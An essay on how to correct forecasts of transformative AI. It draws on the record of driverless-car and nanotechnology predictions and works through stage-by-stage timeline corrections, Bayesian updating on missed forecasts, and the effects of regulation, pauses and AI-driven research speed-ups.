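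Money could still become a bottleneck, as it was for General Motors when it gave up on Cruise. Karpathy compares today's data-centre construction with the telecoms boom of the 1990s, which laid networks years before people needed them, though he doesn't think AI companies are building too much. If customers arrive later than investors expect, some companies will give up, and forecasts that assume steadily growing budgets will be too early. This seems less likely than it was for driverless cars, because AI companies already have large revenues.

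The parallel with cars is much closer for physical work. Karpathy guesses that only 10 to 20% of the economy is knowledge work that someone could do from home. If the share is 15%, AI did all of that work for free, and the people it freed did everything else as productively as today's workers, output would rise by only about 18% (1 ÷ 0.85). AI could raise output much more by inventing better machines or controlling robots. But someone would then have to build the machines, and forecasters should expect delays at that stage like those of a robotaxi fleet.

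### Permission and pauses

Regulation explained little of the delay in driverless cars until the cars worked well. It should matter even less for most office work, because a programmer can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Licensed or regulated work is an exception, because many countries require a doctor to sign a prescription, and the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets extra requirements for AI in areas such as hiring and credit. Karpathy also expects trouble with law and insurance, and asks what the equivalent will be of people putting a cone on a Waymo, as protesters do to make the cars stop.

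Rules could also affect AI at an earlier stage than they affected driverless cars. California's agencies decided when a finished car could carry passengers, whereas a pause on training stronger models would delay the technology itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post urges companies to pause or slow down, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happens and the AI arrives later, the forecast won't have been wrong, because it assumed no such slowdown.

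A pause, like any delay, raises the slippage ratio most for short forecasts. If one company pauses voluntarily, it delays the industry only by as long as the next competitor is behind. An industry-wide pause would have more effect, and companies might agree to one or governments might impose it. OpenAI writes that decisions about rapid self-improvement must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices".

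Forecasters of AI have to allow for the chance that the leading companies will want to go slower, which forecasters of driverless cars did not. This could be the largest new cause of delay, and the record of driverless cars and molecular assemblers doesn't help to estimate it.

### Definitions and incentives

People are already confused about what counts as AGI, as they were about what counts as driverless or as nanotechnology. Karpathy says AGI originally meant a system that could do any economically valuable task as well as a person. People then dropped physical work from the definition, which he calls a major concession. He guesses that knowledge work is at most a fifth of the economy, so the narrower definition leaves out at least four-fifths of it.

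Newer terms are narrower, but it is still hard to judge when they have been met. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. They describe it in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and in another as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. A system that could design a house but not build one might meet only the first description. Christiano's definition, systems "as economically impactful" as cheap simulated experts, is also ambiguous. A scorer could use the date when the economic impact occurs or the date when a system could cause it, and those might be many years apart.

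This error will almost certainly recur in forecasts of transformative AI. Promoters can announce success early by loosening the criteria, and sceptics can delay acknowledging it by adding conditions, as Brooks did with remote assistance.

AI's promoters also seem to have an incentive to predict early dates, as promoters of driverless cars and nanotechnology did. Karpathy attributes much of the talk of very early dates to fundraising and to people making money from attention. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it benefits if investors believe that.

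But some of the earliest dates come from people with no AI product to sell. Lifland and colleagues think transformative AI would be dangerous and want companies to slow down. They may have other biases, since alarming forecasts also attract readers, but fundraising is a poor explanation for their forecast. Christiano's comparison is also evidence against incentives as the main cause of early dates, because people who worked on driverless cars had just as much reason to be optimistic and still doubted his forecast. Readers should probably discount a company's date for its own product, as with cars, and discount other early dates much less.

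Companies' control over the evidence may be a bigger problem than their forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check them. But OpenAI published its agents' 75% failure rate on inference coding, even though that figure does little to help it raise money.

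### The missing step, and AI that does research

Drexler had detailed designs for molecular machines but no plan for building them. AI forecasters are in a much better position, because the technology already works and they can measure how it improves. By some measures, its abilities have doubled every few months. Nanotechnology forecasters had no such data on molecular assemblers.

The parallel is closer for work that needs judgement. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, but nobody has shown an equally good way to teach a model which research question is worth asking. Lifland and colleagues handle this partly by extending the recent trend in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to investigate, which they estimate will reach the required level by the end of 2027. They may be right, but their estimate assumes that the methods behind the trend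 will keep working. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research.

AI can also speed up its own development, unlike driverless cars or nanotechnology, so forecasts could put its arrival too late. In a pilot experiment, METR randomly gave people one of two models and eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times (METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026)). The experiment used a single task with a clear score, which is close to the best case for AI.

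*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because of AI. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI contributed a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

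This assessment is strong evidence against lengthening every AI timeline by the ratio that fitted cars. But it is only one assessment, with a wide range and mostly secret evidence. Forecasts that change so much within three months should have wide margins of error.

Faster research doesn't necessarily shorten the steps that follow it. Suppose a medical AI needs two more years of research, followed by three years of trials, approval and staff training. Doubling the speed of the research cuts the total from five years to four. Even if AI did the research instantly, hospitals would still wait three years, unless AI also found a way to shorten the trials.

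### How strongly each error carries over

| Error | Strength of the parallel | Stage affected |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability gap | Strong where errors are costly or hard to check, weak where tests catch them | From demonstration to unsupervised use |
| Permission | Weak for most office work, strong for licensed and physical work; pauses are a new risk | Use, and also development if there is a pause |
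| Capital | Weak so far, stronger for robots and other machines | Spread to the whole economy |
| Shifting definitions | Strong | Every stage, when someone scores the forecast |
| Promoters' incentives | Moderate | Companies' dates for their own products |
| Possible design without a path | Weak for checkable tasks, moderate for judgement | Development of abilities that AI still lacks |

Christiano's small update looks about right for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, where recent errors have mostly been predicting progress later than it came. The update looks too small for forecasts of when AI will work without supervision across the economy. His 30% could be either kind of forecast, depending on how a scorer reads his definition.

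## Correcting a forecast with this record: a worked example

A reader can use the record to adjust both their trust in a forecaster and the date in a forecast. Both corrections are smaller than the famous failures suggest, at least when the forecaster had nothing to sell.

### How much one miss proves

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, as with Christiano's robotaxis in ten cities. An undecided reader might compare two explanations. Either the forecaster is calibrated, or events they rate at 60% really have a 30% chance. The 30% is illustrative, though Christiano later thought 30 to 40% would have been right. The miss had a 40% chance under the first explanation and a 70% chance under the second. If the reader started with even odds, the probability of overconfidence is now:

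0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.4) = 64%

This only slightly changes how the reader should treat the forecaster's next "60%". Before the miss, they should have treated it as 45%, halfway between the probabilities the two explanations imply. Now they should treat it as 41%.

A more extreme alternative wouldn't change this result much. Even if the second explanation were that such events never happen, its probability would rise to only 71%. A miss is stronger evidence when the forecaster was more confident. If a 90% forecast fails, the probability of the original alternative, that such events happen 30% of the time, rises from 50% to 88%.

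Some errors about AI are stronger evidence than Christiano's miss, and they suggest too much caution instead. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. If we start with even odds that the true chance was 7% or 30% (again illustrative), this result raises the probability that Todd was too cautious to 81%. But his other forecasts count too, and three of the five formal ones he reviewed were within the ranges he had given.

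### Bets that fail together

Christiano made about a dozen similar bets, but they were on nearly the same event, so he was always going to win or lose almost all of them together. The probability of overconfidence is therefore still about 64%. Treating the bets as twelve separate events would wrongly multiply the odds by 1.75 twelve times, giving about 825 to 1 for overconfidence.

Forecasts by different people are usually less closely tied than that. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give a formula for how many independent experts a group is worth, which they take from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*:

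n = J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here J is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales, their average correlation was 0.6. At that level, twelve experts are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to less than 1.7. Broomell and Budescu cite higher correlations in medicine (0.76 to 0.79) and economic modelling (0.82 to 0.96).

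These figures may exaggerate the problem, because only shared errors matter here, and good forecasters also agree when they are right. Even so, a reader who wants to learn much more about forecasters needs forecasts of different events.

### Splitting the forecast into stages

Suppose that in December 2026 an independent forecaster wants to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, counting it as arrived once its economic effects have occurred. The forecaster splits the wait into four stages and gives each a quick, a middle and a slow length, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The lengths below are illustrative and in years.

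| Stage | Quick | Middle | Slow | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: AI can do most expert office work | 1 | 2 | 5 | None |
| Dependable operation: firms can leave it to work alone | 1 | 2 | 5 | Multiply by 1.4 |
| Permission: law and professional rules allow it | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | None |
| Spread: enough firms use it to change the economy | 1 | 3 | 8 | Same middle, but 0.5 to 12 |

Recent forecasts of AI ability give little reason to add time. The survey medians for 2025 that Epoch AI scored were mostly close or too low. Todd looked at 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. For example, most forecasters on a panel he joined expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April.

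Three recent revisions toward earlier dates are only weak evidence for shortening this stage. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The same three forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland and colleagues moved theirs earlier by a larger amount in November. If each revision was equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time by luck. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says he had fixed his two main ones by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards, so a correction based on his older errors would now overshoot.

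For dependable operation, the best available slippage ratio is the 1.4 from Christiano's ten cities. He had no car to promote, and the cars could already drive in traffic when he made the forecast, so he was mostly forecasting the wait for a dependable service. One event is weak evidence for a ratio, but ordinary construction projects have similar delays. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, cite average time overruns of 23% for transport projects, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power, or ratios of 1.23, 1.45 and 1.74.

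The record doesn't provide a ratio for correcting the estimated time to get permission, because regulation caused little of the delay until the cars worked well. A pause in AI training would lengthen the ability stage rather than the permission stage, and the forecaster has to estimate that risk separately.

The evidence on how fast technologies spread is mixed. Solar power took about a third of the time forecast, while mass deployment of driverless cars is taking about two or more times as long as car companies forecast. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than expected. According to Todd, superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they had passed that by July. But he also reports that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. This mixed evidence supports widening the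 forecast's range while keeping its middle the same.

### Stage by stage or all at once

Each of the four stages has three possible lengths, which gives 81 combinations, few enough to check in a spreadsheet. The table compares correcting each stage separately with multiplying the whole forecast by 1.4, on the assumption that the stages' lengths are unrelated.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected by stage | Everything × 1.4 |
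|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance it has arrived | 5.5 years | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| Median | 9 years | 9.9 years | 12.6 years |
| 90% chance it has arrived | 14.5 years | 18.9 years | 20.3 years |
| Chance of arrival within eight years | 43% | 31% | 13% |

The uncorrected median is nine years, although the four middle lengths add up to only 7.5. Each stage's slow length is further from its middle length than its quick length is, so a slow stage usually adds more time than a quick one saves. Adding up best guesses therefore tends to give too early a date, even if every guess is a fair median.

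Correcting each stage separately moves the median from late 2035 to late 2036, while applying a single factor to every stage moves it to mid-2039. The two methods give nearly the same results at the slow end of the forecast and differ most at the early end. The single factor cuts the chance of arrival within eight years by more than two-thirds because it lengthens every stage, including ability, where recent forecasts have if anything underestimated the pace of progress.

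The whole shift in the median comes from the longer wait for dependable operation, and most of the shift at the slow end comes from the wider range for spread. The result is fairly sensitive to the ratio used for dependable operation. A ratio of 2 instead of 1.4 would give a median of 12 years.

The corrected forecast also depends on how long the forecaster expects the ability stage to take. Lifland and colleagues think this stage could be over before 2028. If it were certain to take just one year, the corrected median would fall from 9.9 years to 7.4, or about 2034. Even then, the forecaster could expect most of the wait to come after the ability stage.

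### Counting the same delay twice

British officials have a rule for avoiding double corrections. In HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, an imaginary construction project has an estimated cost of £100 million. Officials add £66 million for optimism, the standard upper allowance for unusual civil engineering. They then identify a specific £30 million risk and spend £10 million to prevent it, so they cut the allowance by £30 million, to £36 million. The total is £146 million. Keeping the full allowance would have made it £176 million, including £30 million for a problem they had already prevented.

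Forecasters can make the same mistake with time. Christiano's ratio of 1.4 already includes any time Waymo spent waiting for permits and building its fleet before it reached ten cities. A forecaster who uses the ratio and then adds a year because "regulators held up the cars" counts that delay twice. The worked example also double-counts slightly, because it stretches one stage by 1.4 and then allows time for permission and spread.

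Some forecasters have also made the correction themselves. Christiano already took driverless cars into account when he gave transformative AI a 30% chance, so a reader who lowers that number because of his lost bets corrects it a second time.

### Stages that overlap or move together

Each length in the example covers only the time a stage adds after the previous one ends. If forecasters instead add up the full length of every stage, they will count any overlap twice and their date will be too late. Suppose a medical AI needs three years to become dependable and two years for approval, but its maker applies after the first year. The total is three years, not five (these numbers are illustrative too). Waymo's stages overlapped this way in Dallas, where it had carried nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list before it opened the service to everyone.

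Treating the stages as unrelated is also risky. In the corrected example, transformative AI arrives in 2.9 years if all four stages are quick. The chance of that is 1 in 256 if the stages are unrelated, but 1 in 4 if a quick first stage guarantees that the others are quick. The true chance is probably somewhere in between, because AI that can do expert work could help engineers make it dependable but can't do much to hurry a legislature. Linked stages would also make very long waits more likely.

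Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes a related warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that people estimating the chance of a later stage should imagine a world in which all the earlier ones have already happened. Yudkowsky suspects that the statistician Nate Silver failed to do this when he underestimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Winning the early contests would have made Trump a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind. For example, if four stages are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance that all four happen is about 6%. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, it is about 26%.

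### Using promoters' errors to correct everyone

Todd found that when leaders of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months. That is a slippage ratio of one to three, which is reasonable to apply to the next date one of them gives. But applying it to Todd's own forecasts would have made them much worse. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 97% on the FrontierMath benchmark in 2030. Tripling the time he allowed would have moved the date to about 2040, but AI had already scored 94% by September 2026.

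The difference may lie in the causes of the errors. *Curbing Optimism Bias and Strategic Misrepresentation in Planning* attributes inaccurate project plans to honest optimism and to deliberate distortion to win support. Independent forecasters may share the optimism, but they have less reason to distort. Some forecasts don't need correcting. Cantarelli and colleagues note that estimators can be too pessimistic, and describe a study of transport projects in Iceland that found no clear reason to correct the estimates, perhaps because they were already fairly accurate.

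### When early and late warnings cost different amounts

Kott and Perconti argue that failing to predict a military technology is just as serious as predicting one that never comes, because a country could face an enemy that has it. For some decisions a late warning is much worse than an early one, and the median is then the wrong date to plan for. If the cost rises steadily with each year of error, the best date to be ready is the one by which the chance of arrival equals:

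cost of being a year early ÷ (cost of being a year early + cost of being a year late)

Suppose a government preparing safety rules thinks that being a year late would be nine times as bad as being a year early. The formula gives 10%, so the government should be ready by the time the chance of arrival reaches 10%. In the example, that is autumn 2032 if it corrects by stage, but summer 2034 if it multiplies everything by 1.4. The choice of method therefore changes the deadline by nearly two years.

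Other people lose more by acting too early, as Tesla buyers did when they paid in advance for self-driving software. If being a year early is three times as bad as being a year late, the same formula gives 75%. A company about to build something that will be useful only after transformative AI arrives, and using the same forecast as the government, should then plan for about 2042.
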